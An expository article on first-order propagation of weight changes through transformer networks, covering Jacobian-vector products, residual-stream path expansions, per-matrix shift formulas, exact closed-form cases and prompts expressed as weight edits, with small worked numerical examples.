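# First-order propagation of a weight change through a neural network, and where it fails

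## What a weight change does inside a network

First-order propagation is a method for predicting how a change in a neural network's weights alters the numbers computed later in the network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, and most of the arithmetic is multiplying a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of numbers (a weight matrix). Training sets the entries of each weight matrix, which then stay the same whatever text the network receives. The vectors the network computes from the text are called activations. If a vector a enters a weight matrix W, the output is W·a.

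If W is altered, the weight change, ΔW, is the new matrix minus the old one. Later activations may change as a result, and the activation shift is an activation's new value minus its old value on the same input text. One way to find the shift is to run both networks and subtract. The first-order estimate instead approximates it using only ΔW and the derivatives of the original network. This estimate is exact for some changes, close for many small ones, and badly wrong for others.

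### Where weight changes come from

Fine-tuning, the most familiar source of weight changes, continues training a finished network on a smaller, chosen body of text, and it usually changes a great many weights slightly. A low-rank adapter does a similar job with far fewer trainable numbers. Training leaves the original matrix fixed and adjusts only an added ΔW = B·A, where B has few columns and A has few rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A factual edit changes one or a few matrices and is meant to give a language model a new answer about a single fact without affecting its other answers. Quantization rounds each weight to a value on a coarse grid (16 values at four bits per weight) to save memory, so ΔW is a table of rounding errors.

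In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) made copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion weights, and added random noise to the weights of each copy. They kept the 50 copies that did best on 200 practice problems and took a majority vote among them. This raised accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 66.6% to 90.8%. When they instead left the weights unchanged and added fixed random numbers to the logits, the scores that the network assigns to each possible next word or word piece, accuracy was 90.7%. Their explanation rests partly on the first-order estimate, which treats the effect of a small weight change anywhere in the network as, to a good approximation, a shift in the logits.

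Measuring the shift that one edit causes on one text is easy enough. Calculating it becomes attractive when there are thousands of candidate edits, or when someone wants to find the ΔW that would produce a given shift. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing wrong predictions in language transformers, addresses the second problem. It uses a first-order approximation in which the change in the network's scores is proportional to ΔW, so the search for a repair becomes a standard optimisation problem. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) point out in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that the activation shift from a useful weight change is also a candidate vector for activation steering, the practice of adding a chosen vector to a network's activations while it runs. Anyone who has fitted a monitor to the activations of one version of a model would also want to know how far the next update will move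 them.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of them takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Writing h for the stream before the layer, and leaving out some details, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the two steps as

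h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the sublayers so far. This view of transformers owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The sublayers do all the processing, and the paper describes the stream as a communication channel that "doesn't do any processing itself".

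Attention moves information between token positions. Three weight matrices turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may look at, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. The sublayer averages the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the average back to the width of the stream. A sublayer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their results.

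The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes D·σ(U·h), apart from some added constants. The up-projection U maps the stream h to a much longer vector, σ applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and the down-projection D maps the result back. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, in which two matrices each act on the stream and the network multiplies their results entry by entry.

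Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Many transformers apply it to the stream at the input of each sublayer. Both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, on a fixed input, it amounts to a linear operation and one scaling factor, and neighbouring matrices can absorb the linear part. This simplification is convenient for studying an unchanged network but less safe for studying a weight change, because an edit that changes the stream also changes the scaling factor.

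To trace an edit, it is useful to separate the matrices that take the residual stream as input from those whose output goes into it, as *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) does. The query, key and value matrices are read matrices, as are the gate and up-projection of a gated MLP. The attention output projection and the MLP down-projection can be called write matrices, since the network adds their output directly to the residual stream. Not every model adds it directly, so this needs checking for each one. Dufour and colleagues note that OLMo-3 normalises a sublayer's output before adding it.

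### The exact shift at the edited matrix

The first stage of an edit's effect takes one line of algebra. The matrix used to produce W·a. It now produces (W + ΔW)·a, and the difference is

(W + ΔW)·a − W·a = ΔW·a

This formula is exact for a ΔW of any size, provided a is the same before and after the edit. That holds when only one matrix is edited and the text is the same, because a depends only on earlier operations, which the edit doesn't change. When a language model writes its own continuation, one different token changes the input to everything that follows, so Dufour and colleagues compared predicted and actual logits on fixed token sequences. If an earlier matrix has also changed, a changes too, and the formula needs further terms.

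The same weight change can shift the output by different amounts, depending on the input a. Suppose a write matrix has first row (1, 0) and second row (2, 1), and its input is a = (1, 3), the activations of two MLP neurons. The output is (1, 5). Raising the entry 2 to 2.5 changes the output to (1, 5.5), a shift of (0, 0.5). If the activations on another text are (0, 3), the output is (0, 3) both before and after the edit. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which each MLP neuron adds to the stream its activation multiplied by its vector of output weights. Changing that vector therefore shifts the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation, with no effect where the activation is zero. Since the same matrix acts at every token position, a text of 500 tokens has 500 local shifts, which can differ widely.

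An edit to a write matrix normally adds ΔW·a to the residual stream unchanged. For a read matrix, ΔW·a is also the exact shift in the matrix's output, but this shift occurs inside the sublayer, and what happens to it before it reaches the stream depends on the matrix. A shift in the queries or keys passes through softmax, whereas a shift in the values is averaged using the existing attention weights and multiplied by the output projection. In a classic MLP, a shift in the up-projection's output passes through σ. In a gated MLP, only the gate's output passes through a nonlinear function, and the network multiplies the result by the up-projection's output. For a matrix followed by σ, *WARP* approximates the shift after σ by multiplying each entry of ΔW·a by the slope of σ at the corresponding original input. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so the estimate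 either keeps or drops each entry of the shift. If the edit pushes an input across zero, the estimate is exact only up to the crossing, because it uses the wrong slope for the rest of the change.

### How later layers respond

Because the stream is a sum, the second stage separates cleanly from the first. After an edit to a write matrix, the shift in the stream at some later depth is

ΔW·a + (the changes in the outputs of all the sublayers in between)

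This is also exact, but the difficulty is in the bracketed term. Each later sublayer receives an altered stream and returns an altered output, which changes the input to the next sublayer. Attention also carries the change to other token positions. The bracketed term can add to ΔW·a or counteract it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads clear information from the stream by adding its negative. The shift at the end of the network may therefore be much larger or smaller than the shift at the edited matrix, and it may point in a different direction.

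To estimate the bracket without running the changed network, we need to know how strongly the later layers react to small disturbances. For a function that takes one number and returns one number, the derivative measures this as the change in the output per unit of change in the input, when the change is very small. The Jacobian does the same for vectors. It is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output changes as the j-th input changes. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives approximately the change in the output.

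In symbols, let F stand for all the computation between the output of the edited matrix and the later activation of interest, with the text and all other weights fixed. Let z be the original output of the edited matrix, u a change in it, and J the Jacobian of F at z. Then, as *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) states the general property,

F(z + u) = F(z) + J·u + an error term

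where the error term shrinks faster than u does as u goes to zero. This holds wherever F has a derivative. An edit to the weights supplies a particular u, namely ΔW·a, and so

activation shift = J·ΔW·a + remainder

The matrix J is the downstream Jacobian, computed in the original network on one particular text. The product J·ΔW·a is the first-order estimate. It includes only the part of the response proportional to ΔW, so doubling ΔW doubles the estimate. The remainder is the true shift minus the estimate, and it contains all the effects that grow with the square of ΔW or in some less regular way. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko write the same estimate using the derivative of the activations with respect to the weights, and call it the pushforward of the weight change.

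The Jacobian J between two stream vectors of width 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, and these describe only one pair of token positions in one text. In practice, one computes the product J·ΔW·a without building J.

### A chain of three weights

All of this fits into a network small enough to work out by hand. Let each layer consist of one weight, so that the whole network is

y = w₃·w₂·w₁·x

with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5, w₃ = 3 and input x = 1. The activations after the three layers are 2, 1 and 3, so y = 3.

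If w₁ rises by 0.2, the local shift is ΔW·a = 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, and the first activation goes from 2 to 2.2. The second layer halves the shift to 0.1 and the third triples it to 0.3, so y goes from 3 to 3.3. The derivative gives the same answer in one step. By the chain rule, as stated in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the Jacobian of a composition of functions is the product of their Jacobians. The Jacobians of the last two layers are the numbers 0.5 and 3, so the downstream Jacobian is 1.5, and y changes by 1.5 · 0.2 = 0.3. In a real network the Jacobians are large matrices, and whether their product enlarges or shrinks a shift depends on the shift's direction as well as on the matrices. *AG-REPA* (2026) makes this point about a model that generates audio.

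The remainder in this example is zero, and it would stay zero if w₁ rose by 200, because y is proportional to w₁ when the other two weights are fixed. If w₂ changed too, the change in y would include a term that the two separate derivatives do not account for.

Adding a fourth layer that squares its input makes the output y², which starts at 9. Raising w₁ by 0.2 changes the output to 3.3² = 10.89, a shift of 1.89. The derivative of y² at y = 3 is 6, so the first-order estimate is 6 · 0.3 = 1.8 and the remainder is 0.09, about 5% of the shift. Halving the weight change to 0.1 halves the estimate to 0.9 and reduces the remainder to a quarter of its size, 0.0225. For larger weight changes, the remainder grows faster than the estimate. If w₁ rises by 2, from 2 to 4, the output goes from 9 to 36. The estimated shift is 18 and the true shift is 27, so the estimate misses a third of the shift.

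## How the first-order estimate is derived and computed

In the chain of three weights, the downstream Jacobian of the first weight was the product of two numbers, 0.5 and 3. A transformer's downstream Jacobian is also a product with one factor per layer, but the factors are matrices, and each one includes the direct path through the residual stream.

### From one sublayer to the next

Take an edit to a write matrix and number the sublayers after it from 1 to n. Let hₖ be the stream that enters sublayer k, with the vectors for all token positions joined into one long vector. The sublayer computes some function fₖ of its input and adds the result to the stream:

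hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ)

Let δₖ be the shift that the edit causes in hₖ. In the changed network the sublayer receives hₖ + δₖ, so the shift after it is

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + [fₖ(hₖ + δₖ) − fₖ(hₖ)]

So far this is exact. The approximation consists of replacing the bracket by Gₖ·δₖ, where Gₖ is the Jacobian of fₖ at the original input hₖ. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this gives

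δₖ₊₁ ≈ (I + Gₖ)·δₖ

The edit supplies the starting value, δ₁ = ΔW·a. Applying the rule once for each sublayer gives the general formula:

δₙ₊₁ ≈ (I + Gₙ)· … ·(I + G₂)·(I + G₁)·ΔW·a

The factors act from right to left, and their product is the downstream Jacobian J. In a network without residual connections, the identity matrices drop out and J is a product of layer Jacobians, as in the chain of three weights. Every Gₖ comes from the original network, so the estimate omits the changes in later sublayers' derivatives that result from changing the stream.

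*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculates such factors exactly for Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. Each factor is the Jacobian of a whole layer, attention and MLP together, and is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for Llama and OLMo. The calculation used 1,000 text samples per layer but gave the layer only one token's activation at a time. Softmax over a single token always assigns it a proportion of 1, so these Jacobians contain no effect of queries or keys and nothing that passes between positions. The paper also averages each layer's 1,000 Jacobians, but multiplying these averages across layers would not generally give the average downstream Jacobian, because the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages.

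### Paths through the residual stream

Multiplying out the brackets for three sublayers gives eight terms:

I + G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₂·G₁ + G₃·G₁ + G₃·G₂ + G₃·G₂·G₁

Each term describes one path the original shift can take. The term I stands for ΔW·a reaching the end unchanged. G₂ is the response of sublayer 2 to ΔW·a, and G₃·G₁ is the response of sublayer 3 to what sublayer 1 added. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ were the numbers 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, a shift of 1 would contribute 1 by the direct path, 0 in total by the paths through one sublayer, −0.07 by those through two and −0.006 by the path through all three. The sum is 0.924, which is also 1.1 · 1.2 · 0.7. The three single-sublayer contributions cancel, which cannot be seen from the total alone.

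A stack of n sublayers has 2ⁿ paths through it. A 32-layer transformer has 64 sublayers, so an edit in the first has 63 after it and about 9.2 quintillion paths to the output. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) proves the corresponding result for gradients, which follow the same paths backwards, and uses it to build a training method that starts with short paths and adds longer ones step by step.

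This only helps if short paths carry most of the effect. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, introduced the path view and found that in a 110-layer residual network, most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep. Short paths can dominate, even though longer ones are more numerous, if each sublayer on a path shrinks its contribution. For example, if each of 64 sublayers added 0.05 times the shift reaching it, the total would be 1.05⁶⁴, or about 22.7, times the original shift, and paths through six or fewer sublayers would supply 97% of it. In a real network, each 0.05 is replaced by a matrix, and the matrices' effects can cancel. The 2016 result also concerns image classifiers, so the range of 10 to 34 need not hold for a language model.

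The path terms add up exactly to the first-order estimate but not to the true shift, because a nonlinear sublayer's response to two disturbances together is not the sum of its responses to each alone. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes a related method, jet expansion, which uses a generalisation of Taylor series to separate the contributions of different paths to a model's prediction.

For most purposes a coarser breakdown is enough:

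δₙ₊₁ ≈ ΔW·a + G₁·δ₁ + G₂·δ₂ + … + Gₙ·δₙ

where each δₖ is now the estimated shift on arrival at sublayer k. This has 65 terms for 64 sublayers, and each shows how much one sublayer adds or removes.

### Changes in several layers

Fine-tuning usually changes every layer. A matrix in the middle of the network then has new weights and also receives a new input. If the input shifts from a to a + δa, the output shifts by

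(W + ΔW)·(a + δa) − W·a = ΔW·a + W·δa + ΔW·δa

The term ΔW·a is the matrix's own contribution, calculated with the original input. W·δa is the shift from earlier layers, passing through the original weights. The last term is a product of two changes, and the first-order estimate drops it. What remains is one term for each changed matrix, each with its own downstream Jacobian:

activation shift ≈ J₁·ΔW₁·a₁ + J₂·ΔW₂·a₂ + …

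In the chain of three weights, the estimated increase in the output is 0.3 when w₁ rises by 0.2 and 0.6 when w₂ rises by 0.1. The estimate for both changes together is 0.9, but the output actually rises by 0.96, from 3 to 3.96. The remaining 0.06 is an interaction term, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses this additivity to work out how the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, should depend on a network's depth. In one case it analyses, the network multiplies each layer's output by a small factor α before adding it to the stream, and the weight updates grow with the size of the gradient. Summing the sizes of the first-order terms over L layers gives a bound on the output shift proportional to L·η·α², where η is the learning rate. The factor α enters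 twice because it scales down both the gradient and the effect of the resulting update. With α = 1/√L the bound no longer depends on depth, so one learning rate suits shallow and deep networks. With α = 1/L the learning rate would have to grow in proportion to L to keep the bound constant. Because the sum ignores the terms' directions, the output would shift by less than the bound if terms from different layers partly cancelled.

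### Formulas for each kind of matrix

The general formula starts from a shift in the residual stream, which the table gives for each kind of edited matrix. The vector x is the sublayer's input after normalisation, D and O are the MLP and attention write matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a gated MLP, R is the gate matrix, r = R·x is its output and b = U·x is the output of the up-projection. The table's attention rows describe one head at one position, where pⱼ is the proportion of attention the head gives to position j.

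| Edited matrix | First-order shift added to the stream |
|---|---|
| Write matrix W | ΔW·a |
| Up-projection U, classic MLP | D·(σ′(U·x) ⊙ ΔU·x) |
| Gate matrix R, gated MLP | D·(σ′(r) ⊙ b ⊙ ΔR·x) |
| Up-projection U, gated MLP | D·(σ(r) ⊙ ΔU·x) |
| Value matrix V | O·Σⱼ pⱼ·ΔV·xⱼ |
| Query matrix Q or key matrix K | O·Σⱼ δpⱼ·V·xⱼ |

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) derives the MLP formulas. The gated case follows from the product rule. Suppose a neuron has r = 2 and b = 3, and σ is ReLU, so its activation is σ(r) · b = 2 · 3 = 6. If edits to both matrices raise r and b by 0.1 each, the estimated change is 3 · 0.1 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.5, and the true change is 2.1 · 3.1 − 6 = 0.51. If r were well below zero, both terms of the estimate would be zero and the edits would have no effect on this text.

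Edits to the query or key matrix act only through the attention proportions. The score that the current position t gives to position j is zⱼ = (Q·xₜ)·(K·xⱼ)/√d, where d is the width of the head. Editing the query matrix shifts this score by (ΔQ·xₜ)·(K·xⱼ)/√d, and editing the key matrix shifts it by (Q·xₜ)·(ΔK·xⱼ)/√d. The derivative of softmax then gives

δpⱼ = pⱼ·(δzⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢ·δzᵢ)

or, in matrix form, δp = (diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·δz, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A position gains attention only if its score rises by more than the weighted average rise. Adding the same amount to all scores changes nothing.

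With two positions, the formula reduces to p(1−p) times the change in the difference between their scores. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when attention splits evenly and 0.0099 when one position holds 99% of it. If an edit raises the difference by 0.4, the estimated change in p is 0.1 in the even case (the true change is 0.099) and 0.0040 in the 99% case (the true change is 0.0033). Small edits to a head's queries and keys therefore barely change its attention when almost all of it is on one token. A change in the proportions affects the output only to the extent that the values at the different positions differ.

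Dufour and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. When they added noise to a single component of OLMo-3's first layer, noise in the query or key path produced 85–89% of the accuracy gain they got from perturbing all weights, against 96–103% for the other components. The gap was larger in the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on a set of school mathematics problems, where perturbing the query and key matrices raised accuracy by 1.4 points, the output projections by 5.5 and the value matrix by 7.6. But the value matrix should not beat the output projections if only the number of operations between an edit and the stream matters. The gains also measure the size of the shift only indirectly, because they are accuracies after selecting and voting among many noisy copies.

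The same derivatives describe how later sublayers respond to a shift in their input. For a gated MLP, Adila and colleagues obtain

G = D·[diag(σ(r))·U + diag(σ′(r) ⊙ b)·R]·N

where N is the Jacobian of the normalisation step. One common kind of normalisation divides h by its length ‖h‖ and multiplies by a constant c. Leaving out learned scale factors, its Jacobian is

N = (c/‖h‖)·(I − h·hᵀ/‖h‖²)

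The bracket removes the part of a shift that points along h itself. If h = (3, 4), a shift of (0.3, 0.4) lengthens the stream but doesn't change the normalised vector. The last step, from the stream to the logits, works the same way. Dufour and colleagues give the logit shift from a write matrix as E·N·ΔW·a, where E is the matrix that turns the normalised stream into logits. For an edit in an earlier layer, the factors (I + Gₖ) go between N and ΔW·a.

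### Later token positions

In the language models discussed here, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so a shift at position 3 can affect position 10 but not position 2. If a head at position 10 gives position 3 an attention proportion of 0.2, a stream shift δ at position 3 adds 0.2·O·V·N·δ to the stream at position 10 through the values. The shift also changes the key at position 3, which changes the proportion itself, and the softmax derivative gives this change to first order. Later attention sublayers can pass the shift on again, including through positions in between.

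Write Jₜᵢ for the part of the downstream Jacobian that leads from position i to position t. The estimate at position t is then

activation shift at t ≈ Σ Jₜᵢ·ΔW·aᵢ, summed over all positions i up to t

At the last token of a 500-token text, this sum has 500 terms. An edit with no local effect at that token can still shift the activations there through its effect at an earlier token.

Training also links positions, in a way that *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) works out for a single training step. The training loss, which measures the error that training reduces, has a gradient at every token position, and the update to the shared weights sums the contributions from all positions. The resulting shift at one position therefore depends on the gradients at the others, and does not necessarily point in the direction that would reduce the loss fastest at that position.

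### Rank-one changes

The simplest kind of weight change has the form ΔW = u·vᵀ, a table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ·vⱼ. Its effect at the edited matrix is

ΔW·a = u·(v·a)

Here v·a is a single number, the sum of the products of matching entries. The input a sets only the size and sign of the edit's effect, which is always along u. The small write-matrix edit discussed earlier, which raised one entry from 2 to 2.5, has this form, with u = (0, 0.5) and v = (1, 0). For this edit, v·a is 1 on the input (1, 3) and 0 on (0, 3).

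For a single position, the first-order estimate becomes

activation shift ≈ (v·a)·J·u

The vector v determines which inputs the edit acts on, and the downstream Jacobian J determines what shift the direction u produces in later layers. Since J depends on the text, two texts with the same strength v·a can still have different shifts downstream. If the edited matrix is a read matrix, u is a direction inside the sublayer, and the operations before the write matrix can change it differently at each token. A low-rank adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight rank-one changes, and its first-order estimate is the sum of their first-order estimates.

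### Computing the estimate without the Jacobian

The amount of computation needed for J·ΔW·a depends heavily on the order of multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while multiplying one of them by a vector takes about 17 million. As *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) points out, only starting from the vector and working outwards avoids ever multiplying two matrices. The result is a Jacobian-vector product.

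Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the estimate without building the separate factors. It runs the original network and carries a second vector, the tangent, alongside each activation. At a weight matrix it multiplies the tangent by the same matrix, at a ReLU it keeps each entry or sets it to zero, and at a softmax it applies the derivative given above. The user can also supply ΔW as the tangent of the weights, for one matrix or for all of them, and a single pass then gives the estimated shift of every later activation. Dufour and colleagues computed their predicted logits this way.

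Published figures put the computation for a Jacobian-vector product at about two to three times that of an ordinary run. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives roughly twice the computation and exactly twice the memory. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) cites an upper bound of 2.5 times the computation, and *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) gives about three times in practice. Each product gives the response to a change in only one direction, so building the full Jacobian with respect to a stream vector of 4,096 entries would take 4,096 products, one for each column.

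Reverse mode is more useful when the quantity of interest is a single number, such as the difference between two logits. It works backwards from the output, and one pass gives the gradient with respect to all the weights. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (2024) contrasts this with forward mode, which needs a separate tangent for each weight. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so memory use rises, and the method takes at most about as much computation as four ordinary runs.

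For one matrix at one position, the gradient from reverse mode is a rank-one table, g·aᵀ. The vector g holds the derivatives of the chosen number with respect to the matrix's output. Any candidate edit then has the estimated effect

change in the chosen number ≈ g·(ΔW·a)

and for a rank-one edit this is just (g·u)·(v·a). With several positions, one adds up these terms. *WARP* relies on the same structure. It edits the layer just before the classifier, where the gradient of the gap between the correct label's score and its strongest rival's is an outer product with the layer's input.

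### Finite differences and rounding

Anyone without automatic differentiation can approximate the derivative by running the network with a small multiple of the edit, ε·ΔW, subtracting the original activations and dividing by ε. It is more accurate to run the network with both +ε·ΔW and −ε·ΔW and divide the difference by 2ε, which cancels the part of the response that grows with the square of ε. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used this two-sided method on a model's loss. They also added the two losses and subtracted twice the original loss to measure the curvature, a calculation that works for activations too.

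A smaller ε reduces the error from curvature but increases the error from rounding. In the chain of weights with a squared output, the output and its derivative with respect to w₁ are both 9, so raising w₁ by 0.001 should change the output to about 9.009. Estimating the derivative from these two outputs works well with 32-bit numbers. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has no number between 9 and 9.0625, so both outputs round to 9 and the estimated derivative is zero. A Jacobian-vector product avoids this problem because it never subtracts two nearly equal outputs, although each of its steps still has a small rounding error.

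### When the estimate is worth computing

For one edit and one text, the estimate saves no time. Computing it with a Jacobian-vector product takes as long as two to three ordinary runs of the network. Running the original and the changed network takes only two, and gives the true shift, including the remainder. If the original activations are already in memory, measuring the shift is even faster, because the changed network only has to run from the edited layer onwards. The estimate is better only when the weight change is so small that rounding error hides the difference between the two runs.

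Reverse mode takes much less compute than re-running the network when there are many candidate edits and a single number to predict. Testing 10,000 edits on 100 texts takes a million runs of changed networks. Reverse mode needs one forward and backward pass per text, which for all 100 texts takes about as much compute as 400 ordinary runs, and then scores each edit by simple multiplication. Scoring a rank-one edit to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes around 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with some seven billion to run a seven-billion-weight model. One can then re-run only the edits with the best scores. Predicting a whole vector of activations for each edit doesn't bring the same saving, because it takes either a new Jacobian-vector product for every edit or thousands of products to build the Jacobian first.

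The estimate also splits exactly into contributions from layers, matrices, token positions and paths, because it is linear in ΔW. A re-run gives only a total. Undoing the changes one layer at a time and re-running after each gives separate effects, but their sum generally differs from the total. The contributions from the split sum to the estimate rather than to the real shift, so they can describe the real shift poorly if the remainder is large.

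Re-running the network can only test edits already proposed, so searching for an edit with a chosen effect also requires the estimate. *WARP* recomputes the derivatives after each step of its search, because one large step could leave the region where the formula is accurate. It then checks the repaired predictions on the actual changed network.

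## Cases in which the shift has an exact formula

For some edits, a formula gives the true shift, including the remainder, without running the changed network. The formula is called a closed form if it uses only ΔW, the original weights, and activations recorded in the original network. This definition is a little loose, because running a network also amounts to evaluating a long formula. The term is useful when the formula avoids most of that computation.

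A closed form can include higher-order terms. In the chain of three weights with a squared output, raising w₁ by t changes the output by exactly 9t + 2.25t², while the first-order estimate is 9t.

### Linear and ReLU networks

In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so y = Wₙ·…·W₂·W₁·x. If Wₖ becomes Wₖ + ΔW, the product splits into two terms. One is the original output, which cancels in the subtraction, and the other is the shift:

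shift = Wₙ·…·Wₖ₊₁·ΔW·Wₖ₋₁·…·W₁·x

The matrices to the left of ΔW form the downstream Jacobian, and everything to its right is the input a, so the first-order estimate is exact for a ΔW of any size. It is still exact if the layers add constants, which cancel, or have residual connections, which turn each W into I + W. It is no longer exact when a second layer also changes, because the expansion then contains a product of the two changes.

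A ReLU network behaves like a linear one as long as no unit downstream of the edit crosses zero, because each unit then keeps its slope of 0 or 1. One Jacobian-vector product is enough to check this condition. It gives an estimated shift for each unit's input, and if adding these shifts to the original inputs changes no signs, the estimate is exact everywhere. Only linear operations lie between the edit and the first ReLU layer after it, so the estimated shifts there are correct. Since no sign changes, the shifts after that layer are correct too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

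The check also shows how much larger the edit could be before the estimate stops being exact. A unit with an original input of 0.8 and an estimated shift of −0.2 reaches zero when the edit is four times as large, and a unit with an input of −0.5 and a shift of 0.1 reaches zero when it is five times as large. If these are the only two units moving towards zero, the estimate is exact up to four times the edit's present size. Softmax and normalisation curve continuously, so the argument does not extend to a whole transformer.

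### The end of the network

The unembedding matrix E multiplies the final normalised stream n to produce the logits. Nothing lies between this matrix and the logits, so an edit to it shifts them by exactly ΔE·n. The probabilities of the next token have a closed form as well. If the logit of token i rises by sᵢ, its new probability is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ·exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ·exp(sⱼ)

The formula follows from dividing the numerator and denominator of the new softmax by the old denominator. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 and only its logit rises, by 1. Its new probability is 0.405, while the first-order estimate is 0.36. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to compute logits and to turn tokens into their initial vectors. Editing that matrix also changes the network's input, so the formula no longer applies.

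The last write matrix in most transformers is the down-projection of the final MLP. An edit to it changes the stream from h to h + u, where u = ΔW·a, and only a normalisation and the unembedding follow. With the normalisation that divides by length and multiplies by c,

logit shift = c·E·[(h + u)/‖h + u‖ − h/‖h‖]

No attention layer follows this matrix, so each token position has its own formula. The formula is exact, but it isn't linear in ΔW. For example, if h = (3, 4), u = (1, −1) and c = 1, the normalised stream goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a shift of (0.2, −0.2), whereas the first-order estimate is (0.224, −0.168). Anyone testing many edits to this matrix can store h and a for each text instead of rerunning the rest of the network.

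### Value and output matrices in one attention layer

If an edit changes only the value matrix V or the output projection O of one layer, the queries and keys in that layer stay the same, and so do the proportions pⱼ. A head's output at one position is O·V·Σⱼ pⱼ·xⱼ. Expanding (O + ΔO)·(V + ΔV) gives the shift as

(O·ΔV + ΔO·V + ΔO·ΔV)·Σⱼ pⱼ·xⱼ

If only one of the two matrices changes, the last product is zero and the formula is linear in the edit. The result is exact for the layer's addition to the stream. Later layers receive a different stream, so their attention proportions can change.

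*DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same property to analyse a diffusion model with image and text streams. It replaces attention with a calculation that applies stored proportions to recomputed values and adds a stored correction. The replacement matches the original attention on the recorded input up to rounding. It can also propagate a change in the values, but not a change in the queries or keys.

### A weight change that produces a chosen shift

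To shift a matrix's output by a chosen vector d on an input a, one can set

ΔW = d·aᵀ/‖a‖²

because ΔW·a = d·(a·a)/‖a‖² = d. Many other matrices would do the same, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. The requirement fixes the product of each row with a, and the shortest row that gives this product points along a. On another input b, the edit shifts the output by d·(a·b)/‖a‖², which is zero only if b is perpendicular to a or d is zero.

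The smallest weight change that produces a given shift on one input can affect other inputs more than a larger change would. In the earlier write-matrix example, raising one entry from 2 to 2.5 shifted the output by (0, 0.5) on the input (1, 3) and had no effect on (0, 3). The smallest edit that produces the same shift on (1, 3) adds 0.05 and 0.15 to the two entries of the second row. This edit is less than a third the size of the first, but it shifts the output on (0, 3) by 0.45, nearly as much as on (1, 3).

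ROME, a method for editing single facts, makes a rank-one change to an MLP down-projection. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) write this update in the form above, where a is the neuron activations at the fact's subject and d is the desired output minus the current output. The original method also adjusts the direction of a to account for the inputs the matrix typically receives.

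Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use this construction to describe a prompt as a weight change. Suppose that the attention output for some token is A without the prompt and A + δ with it, and that the MLP's first matrix W receives this vector. Then the change

ΔW = W·δ·Aᵀ/‖A‖²

gives (W + ΔW)·A = W·(A + δ). The altered MLP therefore computes the same thing without the prompt as the original MLP does with it. The formula needs A to be nonzero. In a block with residual connections, it also needs an added vector, because part of δ bypasses the MLP. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations differed by only about 10⁻⁶. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions and later blocks.

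*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives exact parameter changes for the blocks of Google's Gemma models, which have gated MLPs. Rank-one changes to the gate matrix and the up-projection reproduce the MLP's internal activations. A change to the vector that scales the MLP's output then adds the part of δ that bypasses the MLP. This requires dividing by the entries of the MLP's unscaled output, so none of them can be zero. The changes can be made one layer at a time, since a layer with the right output gives the next layer the right input.

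In tests on Gemma 3 with 32-bit numbers, the altered model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. In bfloat16, agreement was 87.5%, because dividing by very small numbers magnifies rounding errors. A more stable version of the update raised agreement to 98%.

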